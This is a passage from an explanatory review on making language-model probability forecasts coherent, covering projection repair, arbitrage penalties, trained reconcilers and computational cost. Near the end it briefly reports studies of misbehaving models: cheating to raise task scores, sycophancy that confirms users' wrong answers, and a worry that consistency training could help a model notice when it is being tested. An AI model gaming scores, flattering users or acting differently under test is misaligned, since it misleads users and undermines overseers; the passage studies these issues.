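The final repair improved the score by about 0.014 for negation, 0.008 for "A and B" and 0.005 for exclusive outcomes, all statistically significant. For "A or B", the score got worse by about 0.003, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). These forecasts were poor to begin with, since answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

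Mixing different models caused much of the incoherence, but not all of it. When Kotawala replaced the four different models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the relation. In a further test, taking 32 samples per question instead of eight made almost no difference, so random variation between samples was not the main cause.

### The failure on "A or B" questions

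Kotawala attributes the worse scores to outcomes that broke the declared relation. The dominance proof supports this explanation, because it shows that exact repair can raise a group's total error only if the group's recorded outcomes break the relation. Outcomes could break the relation if, for example, the combined question had slightly different rules for what counts as "yes".

Such a mismatch can do a lot of harm, as one of the most incoherent groups in the test shows. The models gave A a probability of 0.00, B 0.02, and "A or B" 0.92. The last answer should be at most the sum of the other two, so it is 0.90 too high. Least squares spreads the correction over all three answers and gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.62.

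If neither A nor B happens and the record is consistent, repair lowers the total squared error from 0.85 to 0.58. But if the record is inconsistent, with "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B", repair raises the error from 0.007 to 0.34. A few such records could cancel out the gains from many ordinary groups.

### When repair pays

The gains came mostly from the most incoherent groups, as the theory predicts. Kotawala sorted 1,770 combined groups with known outcomes by residual. Repair had no measurable effect in the half with residuals of at most 0.004. It improved the Brier score by 0.012 in the next quarter and by 0.054 in the top quarter, where residuals were above 0.154.

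Stronger models had smaller residuals, but repair still helped. Kotawala repeated the test on the 67 Polymarket events, where exactly one outcome could happen, with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average residual was 0.072, compared with 0.118 for the weaker models, but 98% of the combined groups were still incoherent. Repair improved the Brier score by 0.012 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.015). The paper gives two different figures for the weaker models' improvement on these events, 0.005 and 0.018, so it is unclear whether repair helped the stronger models more or less. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested.

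Ordinary recalibration did more for accuracy than coherence repair. In a separate comparison, each model, working alone, answered whole groups of questions from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, and the average Brier score was 0.220. Projection lowered it to 0.208. *Platt scaling*, which uses past outcomes to correct a model's habitual over- or underconfidence, lowered it to 0.185. Using both lowered it to 0.182. But projection needs no past outcomes, so it is useful for new kinds of questions.

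Asking each model directly for a joint distribution gave the best score in this comparison, 0.153. Coherence can't explain all of that advantage, because the projected answers were coherent too. Perhaps the models forecast better when they considered the related questions together, but the comparison doesn't test this.

The practical value of repair also depends on how the probabilities are used. Kotawala simulated bettors acting on the forecasts in groups of questions where exactly one resolved "yes". For a bettor who divided the stake in proportion to the stated probabilities, repair raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.168. Under two stricter betting rules that already corrected the incoherence, the gain was 0.006, indistinguishable from zero. Software that already corrects contradictions before acting may therefore gain little from a separate repair step.

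### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that comes up with related questions itself. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and puts both to an ordinary language model. It then finds the coherent answers that an arbitrageur would use to make the largest guaranteed profit against the model in a logarithmic market. For questions without conditions, the repair matched to the logarithmic score would give the same answers. The system returns the repaired answer to the original question and discards the rest.

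ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still contradict each other, because each question gets its own group of related questions. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. For the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65, even though the two questions mean the same thing.

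Applying the system to its own output reduces this problem, since each round brings in more of the related answers. Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Here are the shares of tests that it failed on questions drawn from news articles when the system used only negation:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini alone | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation sum to one | 43% | 33% | 9% |
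| A paraphrase gets the same answer | 27% | 36% | 17% |
| An implied statement is at least as probable | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| "A or B" is within its limits | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| "A and B" is within its limits | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 38% | 58% | 66% |

Results on negation improved greatly, as did results on some of the tests that the system didn't target, but failures on "A and B" more than tripled. This can happen when the model gives "A and B" a probability of 0.10 and its negation 0.50, and the system changes the probability of "A and B" to 0.25. If the model gives A 0.20 and "not A" 0.80, the system leaves that pair unchanged because it is already coherent, so "A and B" ends up more probable than A.

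Using negation and paraphrase together improved results on both tests. The system gained least from the law of total probability, which links a statement to a second question. Paleka and colleagues had expected the added information about that question to improve forecasts generally, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

None of the versions reliably made the forecasts more accurate. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns the total error over a whole group. ArbitrageForecaster returns one answer from each group, and Kato's result shows that a single answer isn't guaranteed to improve. For instance, if a model's answer to a plain question is more accurate than its answer to the negation, combining the two may make the better answer worse.

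ArbitrageForecaster also needs many calls to the language model. With negation alone, each round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16, plus the calls that write the new questions. Using all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules would take 49 calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, for four rounds, at an estimated $2,500 per question. A designer who knows the questions in advance can avoid most of these calls by collecting one answer to each, repairing the whole group once and storing the result. The stored answers are also coherent with each other, unlike ArbitrageForecaster's.

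### Conditional probabilities

The dominance proof doesn't cover conditional probabilities, because their coherent set is curved and a straight line between two coherent points can leave it. Several coherent points may also each be closer to the original judgments than any coherent point around them, so a search can stop at one that isn't the closest overall.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B given A 0.6, and "A and B" 0.4. The first two multiply to 0.3, so the answers are incoherent. All of these repairs work:

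| Repair | A | B given A | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only "A and B" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Change only "B given A" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Change only A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Least squares | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Least squares makes the smallest total squared change, but that isn't a reason to think the repaired probabilities are the most accurate. It treats a change of 0.1 in "B given A" the same as a change of 0.1 in A, even though the conditional probability matters only if A happens.

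Repeated repair also has a conceptual problem. Applying ArbitrageForecaster's conditional rules to their own output would require asking questions such as "how likely is A, given (B given C)?" Paleka and colleagues note that such expressions have no basis in probability theory.

A designer can avoid these difficulties by searching for a joint distribution and calculating every answer from it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, define the best joint distribution q as the one that minimises

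**Σ_z μ(z) · D(stated answer to z ‖ answer to z from q).**

Here z runs over the conditional questions, μ(z) is z's weight, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Wu and colleagues point out that the best joint distribution is undefined until someone chooses the weights.

Another obstacle is the number of possible questions. With ten yes/no variables, there are 5,120 ways to ask about one variable given the values of the other nine, and a designer can usually ask only a sample of them. Wu and colleagues studied joint distributions built from pairwise links between d variables. They proved that, within certain limits, the expected extra error from asking only B random questions eventually falls in proportion to d²/B, so doubling the number of questions halves it. However, no sample size removes the disagreement among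 the model's own answers.

### Choosing which answers to move

The weights matter because improving the fit to some answers can worsen the fit to others. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.3 whether or not there is heavy traffic, but gives heavy traffic a probability of 0.8 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. No joint distribution can match all four answers, because the answers about rain imply that rain and traffic are unrelated, while the answers about traffic imply that they are related.

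If we keep the overall chance of rain at 0.3 and match the answers about traffic exactly, the chance of rain becomes 0.46 when there is heavy traffic and 0.13 when there isn't. Matching the answers about rain instead would make the two traffic probabilities equal. Logic alone doesn't determine which pair of answers to keep.

Wu and colleagues found such trade-offs in TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They held the network's unconditional probabilities fixed and fitted joint distributions to its conditional answers on three datasets. Fitting the answers in one direction, such as traffic given rain, didn't necessarily improve the fit in the other direction. The effect varied with the dataset and the direction fitted. All 1,152 fits in the study's main extension passed numerical checks, so faulty optimisation probably doesn't explain the trade-offs. The study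 measured agreement with TabPFN's own answers, not with actual outcomes, so it doesn't show which choice predicts better.

The same choice arises with unconditional answers, where it is easier to handle. With equal weights, the pair 0.9 and 0.3 becomes 0.8 and 0.2. If the designer trusts the first answer more and gives it three times the weight, the first answer moves by 0.05 and the second by 0.15, which gives 0.85 and 0.15. The dominance proof still holds, but for the weighted error. To choose good weights, the designer needs evidence about which kinds of question the model answers well, such as its record on past questions.

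### Finding relations that nobody declared

Projection can remove a contradiction only if the software has been given the relation that the probabilities violate. Kotawala's method needs an explicit list of these relations, which a designer can supply when a system divides a question into fixed parts. The relations are harder to recover when AI agents divide up a task in free-form text, and Kotawala leaves that problem open.

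Early work on language models repaired yes/no beliefs instead of probabilities. BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) changed answers that clashed with hand-written rules, such as "every swallow is a bird". ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) replaced the hand-written rules with a second model that predicted whether one answer supported or contradicted another.

Comparing answers two at a time can miss a contradiction among three or more. Suppose every worker is on either the day shift or the night shift, and a model accepts these claims:

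- Anna and Ben work different shifts.
- Ben and Carla work different shifts.
- Anna and Carla work different shifts.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't, because there are only two shifts. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets of claims can also pass every pairwise check even though the claims can't all be true.

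The same problem affects probabilities. If a model gives each of the three claims about the shifts a probability of 0.9, every pair of answers is coherent. But at most two of the claims can be true, so coherent probabilities would sum to at most 2, and these sum to 2.7. Once someone adds this limit as a constraint, least squares lowers each probability to 0.67.

He and colleagues use a language model to find conflicts of this kind. Their system, QXR, asks the model whether a set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QXR splits the set in two and checks each half. When a conflict involves claims from both halves, each half may look consistent alone, so QXR includes one half in its checks while it narrows down the other. It continues until removing any remaining claim would resolve the conflict. If the model always judges consistency correctly, the number of checks grows roughly as k log n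 for a conflict of k claims in a set of n, so even a large set needs relatively few.

QXR then deletes a small set of claims whose removal resolves all the conflicts found so far, and repeats the process until the judge finds no more. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so QXR uses a fast approximation. In tests on fact-checking data and conflicting search results, it kept substantially more of the valid claims than a language model that judged the whole set at once.

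He and colleagues delete claims rather than adjust probabilities, but a designer could use the conflicts they find as declared relations. If k claims can't all be true, their probabilities can't sum to more than k − 1. The judge is the weak point, because language models sometimes report conflicts that don't exist. A conflict reported in error would become a false relation, and projection could then make accurate answers worse.

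## Can a model be trained to be coherent?

Training can make a model much more coherent, and in several experiments it did so without any loss of accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee coherence on any particular set of questions. Designers also have to combine a penalty for incoherence with a reward for accuracy, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving uninformative answers.

### Adding incoherence to the training objective

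Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the *loss*. A designer who wants coherent answers adds a term to it:

**loss = task loss + λ × incoherence.**

The task loss measures mistakes on the model's main job, and the weight λ sets how much coherence counts. The incoherence term can be the arbitrage profit. For the 60/60 election forecast, the arbitrageur sells a ticket on each party and the profit is 0.10. Lowering either probability reduces the profit, so training lowers both. In general, training lowers the probabilities at which the arbitrageur sells and raises those at which the arbitrageur buys. The term has no further effect once the answers are coherent, whether they are 50/50 or 30/60.

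Andrews suggests calculating this penalty on events that software generates, so that the relationships between them are known. Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a batch, because answers given in different roles need not agree. Each event can appear in several wordings, and any disagreement between the model's answers to them counts towards the penalty. Andrews proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices but did not test any of them in training.

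Older penalties can push a model towards overconfidence. Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced *semantic loss* in 2018. It treats a network's answers as independent and equals −ln of the probability that they obey a rule. If at most one party can win, the 60/60 forecast breaks the rule with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.45. The coherent forecast of 50/50 still has a loss of 0.29, while 100/0 has none. The arbitrage profit is zero for both coherent forecasts, so using it as a penalty doesn't favour the more confident one. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari applied logical losses to language models in 2024, using a fixed set of facts and rules.

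### Two authors who disagree

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in text written by many people. Dragonevskiy argues that this objective makes a model's answers depend on the style of the question, however large the model or its training data.

Suppose one author says the Amazon is longer than the Nile, another says it isn't, and each wrote half the texts about the two rivers. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so the first wrote 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly gives "the Amazon is longer" a probability of 0.80 in a formal context and 0.20 in an informal one.

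Each answer is coherent on its own, since the negation gets 0.20 in the formal context and 0.80 in the informal one. But an arbitrageur can sell a ticket at 0.80 in the formal context, buy one at 0.20 in the informal context, and keep 0.60 whichever river is longer, a profit of 0.30 per unit staked.

In the general version, each author uses their preferred style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so ρ is 0.6 in this example. The model's two answers are then

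**(1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2,**

which differ by ρ and allow a guaranteed profit of ρ/2 per unit staked. More data doesn't help, because it only teaches the model these two numbers more precisely.

One objection is that the model has made no mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing and a good predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user who asks a formal question is not one of the two authors, and the user's choice of style is not evidence about the rivers. Next-word training scores each text separately and never compares answers to the same question in two styles. It therefore rewards imitating the authors well, but users want an answer that doesn't depend on how they ask.

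The reply is convincing only where the wording carries no information, and someone has to judge when that is true. The proof assumes a model trained only to imitate text. Developers train chat models further, often with rewards for correct answers, which may shrink the effect. The argument identifies one source of incoherence but doesn't show how much incoherence from that source remains in current models.

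### Incoherence before training

Dragonevskiy tested four small open models for the predicted effect, using 600 groups of related statements about invented objects and real facts. The models answered in several formats, and Dragonevskiy read their probabilities from the next word they would produce. The cross-format columns below compare yes/no questions in Russian with true/false questions in English. All profits are per unit staked.

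| Model | Median profit within a format | Average profit across formats | Statements with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if every median in the first column was below 0.05, and all of them were. The larger gaps between formats fit the two-author argument, but Dragonevskiy picked them out after seeing the data. A small model that understands one language better than the other could produce the same gaps.

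The 7B model's low median is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was nearly certain of almost everything. For every type of statement, at least nine in ten of its answers were below about 5% or above about 95%. Answers this extreme are almost perfectly coherent when the model's yes/no judgments agree and badly incoherent when they don't. Its median profit was zero on capital cities, but 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.50 for a pair of answers.

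### Collapse into uninformative answers

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts and added a penalty for two kinds of incoherence: probabilities for a statement and its negation that did not sum to one, and different probabilities for the same statement in the two formats. The penalty almost eliminated the negation errors, but two of the four runs did no better than guessing on questions that required chaining two comparisons, such as "A is larger than B, and B is larger than C".

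The collapse took two forms, both of which avoid the penalty completely. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a third term to the loss, which applied to statements whose truth was known:

**loss = task loss + λ × arbitrage profit + μ × (stated probability − truth)².**

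The last term is the Brier score, which makes 0.5 a costly answer to a question with a known answer. Statements about invented objects were exempt, since 0.5 is often the honest answer there. These are the averages for statements that the model had not seen in training:

| | Before training | Facts only (10 runs) | Facts and penalty (4 runs) | Facts, penalty and Brier term (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
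| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Across formats, average profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Chained comparisons, average profit | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs with all three terms met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. Of the other two, one got clearly worse, and one reached 84.0% accuracy on chained comparisons, just below the required 85%.

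The Brier term may not be the only change that helped prevent collapse. Dragonevskiy also reduced λ from 1.0 to 0.3, and began saving the model every 200 steps and keeping the version that was most accurate and coherent on separate test questions. The smaller λ was not essential, because four further runs with λ at 1.0 averaged 95.1% on chained comparisons. But keeping the best saved version could by itself have produced good models from some runs that later collapsed.

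Another experiment removed the arbitrage penalty and kept the Brier term. The cross-format profit was then 0.137, no better than training on facts alone, so the penalty caused the improvement across formats. On negation, the Brier term alone reduced the profit from 0.282 to 0.118. This makes sense because a model that learns the right answers to a statement and its negation will also give them probabilities that sum to one.

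### Transfer to new patterns, wordings and models

Training on pairs of answers also made the model more coherent on chained comparisons, which involve three statements and which the training penalty did not cover. Dragonevskiy had predicted that the benefit would not transfer to them. The first experiment found no improvement over the original model on conjunctions, another pattern the penalty did not cover (0.069 compared with 0.070). The benefit may therefore depend on shared vocabulary, since the training had included negations of the same comparisons that appeared in the chains.

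The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters from another developer. Compared with training on facts alone, it cut the average cross-format profit from 0.125 to 0.061 and raised accuracy on facts from 77.6% to 82.2%. When Dragonevskiy replaced the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with an unfamiliar one meaning "it is false that", the method's median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model trained only on facts. The method's median profit was almost exactly zero with the familiar phrase, so a little of the improvement depended on the wording.

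Qwen2.5-7B was harder to train. The penalty removed its negation errors and cut its cross-format profit from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. None of four more runs with a smaller λ or a larger μ collapsed, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved.

In these experiments, software could calculate the best bets because Dragonevskiy had specified how the statements were related. Ordinary text doesn't come with such a list, so one experiment replaced the calculation with a small network that learned where to bet. The network was given four real contradictions and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. After training, it placed 75% of its bets on the real contradictions, up from about 50%, and the language model became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments. However, accuracy on chained comparisons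 was only 73.5%. The statements still came from templates, so nobody knows yet whether the approach works on free text.

### Accuracy training and coherence

Training a model only for accuracy can make it less coherent. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training on facts alone raised accuracy by 28 percentage points but increased all three kinds of incoherence in the table above. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) found the same in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images (*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*).

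In one of Noh and colleagues' examples, a model had to say where a guitar was in relation to a dog. It gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the question offered "upper left or bottom right" as a single option, the model gave that option only 0.31, although it covers more cases. Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave each one, on average, 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of the probabilities it gave the separate options. Ordinary training on correct answers raised this model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but it also increased the average total variation between its answers to the original and regrouped questions from 14.8 to 19.3 points.

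Training models to forecast has had a better effect on coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to predict events. Although the training did not reward coherence, the model's arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests fell by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunctions, but it got worse on negation.

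### Training towards a coherent target

Noh and colleagues' method, CORE, trains the model to copy coherent answers instead of penalising it for contradictions. For each training question, it sets target probabilities by mixing 70% of the original model's probabilities with 30% of a distribution that puts nearly all the probability on the correct option. It then adds up these targets to get the targets for every regrouped version of the question.

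Suppose the original model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and A is correct. The targets are about 0.71, 0.215 and 0.075, and the target for "B or C" is the sum of the last two, 0.29. A model that matches every target is coherent on the training questions.

The model samples an answer a and receives the reward

**log(target probability of a) − log(model's probability of a).**

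The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the targets. Without the second term, the model would do best by putting all its probability on whichever option had the highest target. In pilot runs without it, merged options that didn't contain the correct answer got about four to five times the total probability of their parts.

CORE reduced the smallest model's gap from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised its accuracy to 67.1%. The best alternative method trained on the same regrouped questions left a gap of 9.4 points. CORE also reduced the gap without lowering accuracy in four larger models, with up to 26 billion parameters, and for ways of merging options that were not in the training data.

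In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, showing each model its earlier answers each time. If a model starts by giving option A a probability of 0.6, its later probabilities for A should still average 0.6, because its own guesses are not new evidence. Instead, the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained the models to give the later probabilities sooner.

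This greatly reduced the drift and left accuracy about the same, but its effect on calibration was mixed, since a model can settle on a stable probability that is wrong. When Llama was asked directly on one set of science questions, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.125. After training, the gap was 0.194 with one sample answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five.

### A trained reconciler

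A designer can also leave the forecasting model unchanged and train a second model to reconcile its answers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as the negation or a version with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1 then forecast the answers to the original and related questions with the help of a news search. The second model, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was trained to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and give new probabilities.

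Yuan and colleagues trained this second model on three roughly equal terms: the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for contradictions, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions that appeared after its release. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should sum to one | Implied events |
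|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed every contradiction but used only the probabilities. The reconciler also used the reasoning behind them, which could show, for example, that one forecast relied on a news report not considered in another. Without that reasoning, the reconciler's improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as projection's. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from combining evidence, not from coherence itself.

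The reconciler left some contradictions, which a designer could remove by projecting its answers afterwards. But the method still needs declared relations and several forecasts for every question, which are two of the main drawbacks of repair.

### Self-consistency beyond probabilities

Probabilities are only one thing a model can contradict itself about. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on groups of related answers instead of scoring each answer separately. They define a function φ that gives a group of answers a higher score when the answers fit together, and add its average to the usual objective:

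**maximise: usual objective + λ × average of φ(questions, answers).**

For probabilities, φ could be minus the arbitrage profit. For flattery, it could check that an answer doesn't change when the user expresses an opinion. Pres and colleagues describe two alternatives to this soft penalty. One allows only parameters that satisfy the consistency rule exactly, and the other trains the model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies it. Andrews and Sarkar note that the linear program suits this kind of training because it scores a whole group of answers exactly, whereas a learned judge would add noise.

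When a model's answers conflict, a consistency score doesn't determine which one should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. If the model says it would refuse a request but then complies, training can make it either refuse or describe a looser rule. Both changes raise the score, but they have very different consequences for safety.

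Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might score well on consistency by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, a failure similar to the collapse in Dragonevskiy's experiments. They therefore recommend keeping a reward for helpful and specific answers. They also discuss the concern that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, but they still consider tests for deception essential.

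### What training adds and what it can't guarantee

Training can make a model more coherent on questions that nobody listed in advance, with one query per question and no repair step. Noh and colleagues note that software could calculate the probability of "upper left or bottom right" by adding two earlier answers, but only if it had a record of which original options the merged one contained. That record is often missing when a user or another program writes the options, so the model itself has to be coherent. Probabilistic programs, constraint layers and projection all need someone to specify the variables or relations first.

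The drawback is that training doesn't guarantee coherence. A model with a low average penalty in training can still produce a large contradiction on the next question, and every trained system described here remained somewhat incoherent. An application that needs exact coherence therefore needs a joint distribution or a repair step.

Training for coherence also can't teach a model facts, because the penalty doesn't correct beliefs that are false but coherent. Only the loss terms that compare answers with known outcomes push the model towards the truth, and they cover only questions whose answers are already known.

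Consistency training can even strengthen a fault that is already stable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods included training a model on its most confident answers and on its own revised drafts. They generally reduced both cheating to raise task scores and the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a few harmful examples. But more often than not, every method increased sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

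These methods reward agreement among a model's answers rather than coherent probabilities, so they provide only indirect evidence about coherence penalties. Much of the improvement also came simply from training the models on their own outputs. A model that always agrees with the user is consistent in a way, so a designer who adds a coherence term should check separately for faults like this.

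## Which approach costs less and predicts better?

Repairing answers by projection usually takes fewer resources if someone can list the relations between the questions. Which approach predicts better depends on the task. When forecasts for the parts must add up to a total, forecasts from networks trained with that constraint have often scored better than forecasts repaired afterwards. For stock prices, a simple repair predicted better than the built-in designs. Researchers don't yet seem to have fully compared the two approaches on the probabilities that language models state.

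### Why exact coherence is expensive

Checking whether a set of answers is coherent is NP-complete. A solution is easy to verify, because if n answers are coherent, some joint distribution over at most n + 1 worlds produces them. Finding those worlds is hard, because n unrelated yes/no statements have 2ⁿ possible worlds. No known method avoids this growth in every case.

Building coherence in can still leave a hard computation. A Bayesian network is always coherent, but calculating an exact answer from it is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Forty yes/no variables have about a trillion possible combinations of values, and in the worst case the calculation has to cover a large share of them. A designer can instead compile the rules into a circuit in advance, but some sets of rules need an exponentially large circuit.

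The designs therefore differ mainly in when they pay:

- A probabilistic program needs a new calculation for each new question.
- A circuit takes time to compile, but then each answer needs only one pass through it.
- Training for coherence costs computing time once and nothing per question.
- Projection costs almost nothing in advance but has to run on every new group of answers.

If compiling a circuit takes an hour and projecting a group of answers takes a millisecond, projection would have to run 3.6 million times to use as much computing time. Repair therefore suits questions that change often, while building coherence in suits a fixed set that people ask many times.

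### Conditional answers

Conditional probabilities can be hard to check even when there are only two sets of them. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, considers a model that gives the probability of x given y and of y given x, where x and y may each be a long list of yes/no facts. If no probability is zero, a joint distribution fits both sets of answers exactly when every pair of x values and every pair of y values satisfies

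**p(x₁|y₁) · p(y₁|x₂) · p(x₂|y₂) · p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) · p(x₁|y₂) · p(y₂|x₂) · p(x₂|y₁).**

If a joint distribution exists, multiplying either side by p(x₁)p(x₂)p(y₁)p(y₂) gives the product of the same four joint probabilities, so the two sides must be equal. The earlier answers about rain and traffic fail this test. In those answers, the probability of rain was 0.3 whatever the traffic, and the probability of heavy traffic was 0.8 with rain and 0.4 without. The left side is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.017, and the right side is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.101.

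One failed equation proves that the answers are incompatible, but confirming that none fails can take a very long time. With 20 yes/no facts on each side, there are about a trillion equations to check, not counting redundant ones. Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. If some probabilities are zero, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe is harder.

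A compatible joint distribution may also be too large to store. Emerson shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, two compact conditional models can have a joint distribution that no compact circuit represents. A designer who wants one stored distribution to answer every question may therefore have to accept a simpler one that only approximates the model's answers.

Wu and colleagues split the error of such an approximation into three parts: disagreement among the model's answers, limits of the chosen family of distributions, and error from asking too few questions. Only the last part shrinks with more questions, eventually at the d²/B rate described earlier. They proved that, in the setting they studied, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Doubling the number of variables d therefore requires about four times as many questions B for the same precision.

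### Cheaper checks on a few statements at a time

A designer can avoid most of this computation by checking only small groups of statements. Dragonevskiy arranges these checks in a hierarchy, where the arbitrageur at level k may bet on at most k related statements at once. Level 2 catches a statement and its negation whose probabilities don't sum to one. It misses the three claims about work shifts that each got a probability of 0.9, but level 3 catches them. The guaranteed profit never falls from one level to the next, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when k equals the number of statements.

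For a fixed k, the work of checking groups of k statements grows only polynomially with the total number of statements. One hundred statements contain 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight worlds, while checking all 100 together might require considering 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 10³⁰.

Partial repair keeps the accuracy guarantee. The set of answers that pass a given level is larger than the coherent set, but it is still convex and contains every world. The earlier proof uses only these two properties, so projecting onto this larger set also lowers the total squared error whatever happens.

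Small violations can add up along a chain of reasoning. Suppose each step combines the previous conclusion with m other premises, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the model's probability for the new conclusion may fall short of the coherent minimum by at most δ. After n steps, the doubt about the conclusion is at most

**doubt about the starting point + n(mε + δ).**

If an argument starts from a claim with probability 0.99 and each step adds another premise with probability 0.99, coherent answers must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.89 after ten steps. If each step can fall 0.005 below the coherent minimum, that figure drops to 0.84. An occasional contradiction of 0.005 may not matter for a single question, but it matters more for a system that reasons in many steps.

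### Prompts and planners compared with projection

Kotawala compared projection with several ways of getting language models to reconcile their own answers. Each question in a group asked about one of several outcomes, exactly one of which would happen. Each question in the group went to a different model, and each call produced eight sampled probabilities. The table gives the average least-squares distance from coherence.

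| Method | Groups | Distance without method | Distance with method | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search before each answer | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 1, plus a search |
| Prompt lists all the outcomes | 100 | 0.235 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Prompt also says they must sum to 1 | 100 | 0.235 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Another model reconciles the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 1, plus 1 per group |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner | 100 | 0.235 | 0.004 to 0.009 | 4.7 to 4.9 |
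| GPT-5.5 as planner | 100 | 0.235 | 0.000 | 6.5 to 7.0 |
| Projection | 100 | 0.214 | 0.000 | 1, plus about 1 ms per group |

Web searches made many groups less coherent. For a question about the world's population in 2027, every model found United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion and gave its own range a probability of about 0.7. The three probabilities summed to 2.22, compared with 1.25 without the searches. No model saw the other ranges, so the same evidence seemed to support each one.

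Showing the alternatives helped much more than adding an instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1, which made no statistically significant difference. In 18 of the 100 groups, answers to the prompt with the full instructions were less coherent than answers to separate questions, mostly where the separate answers were already close to coherent.

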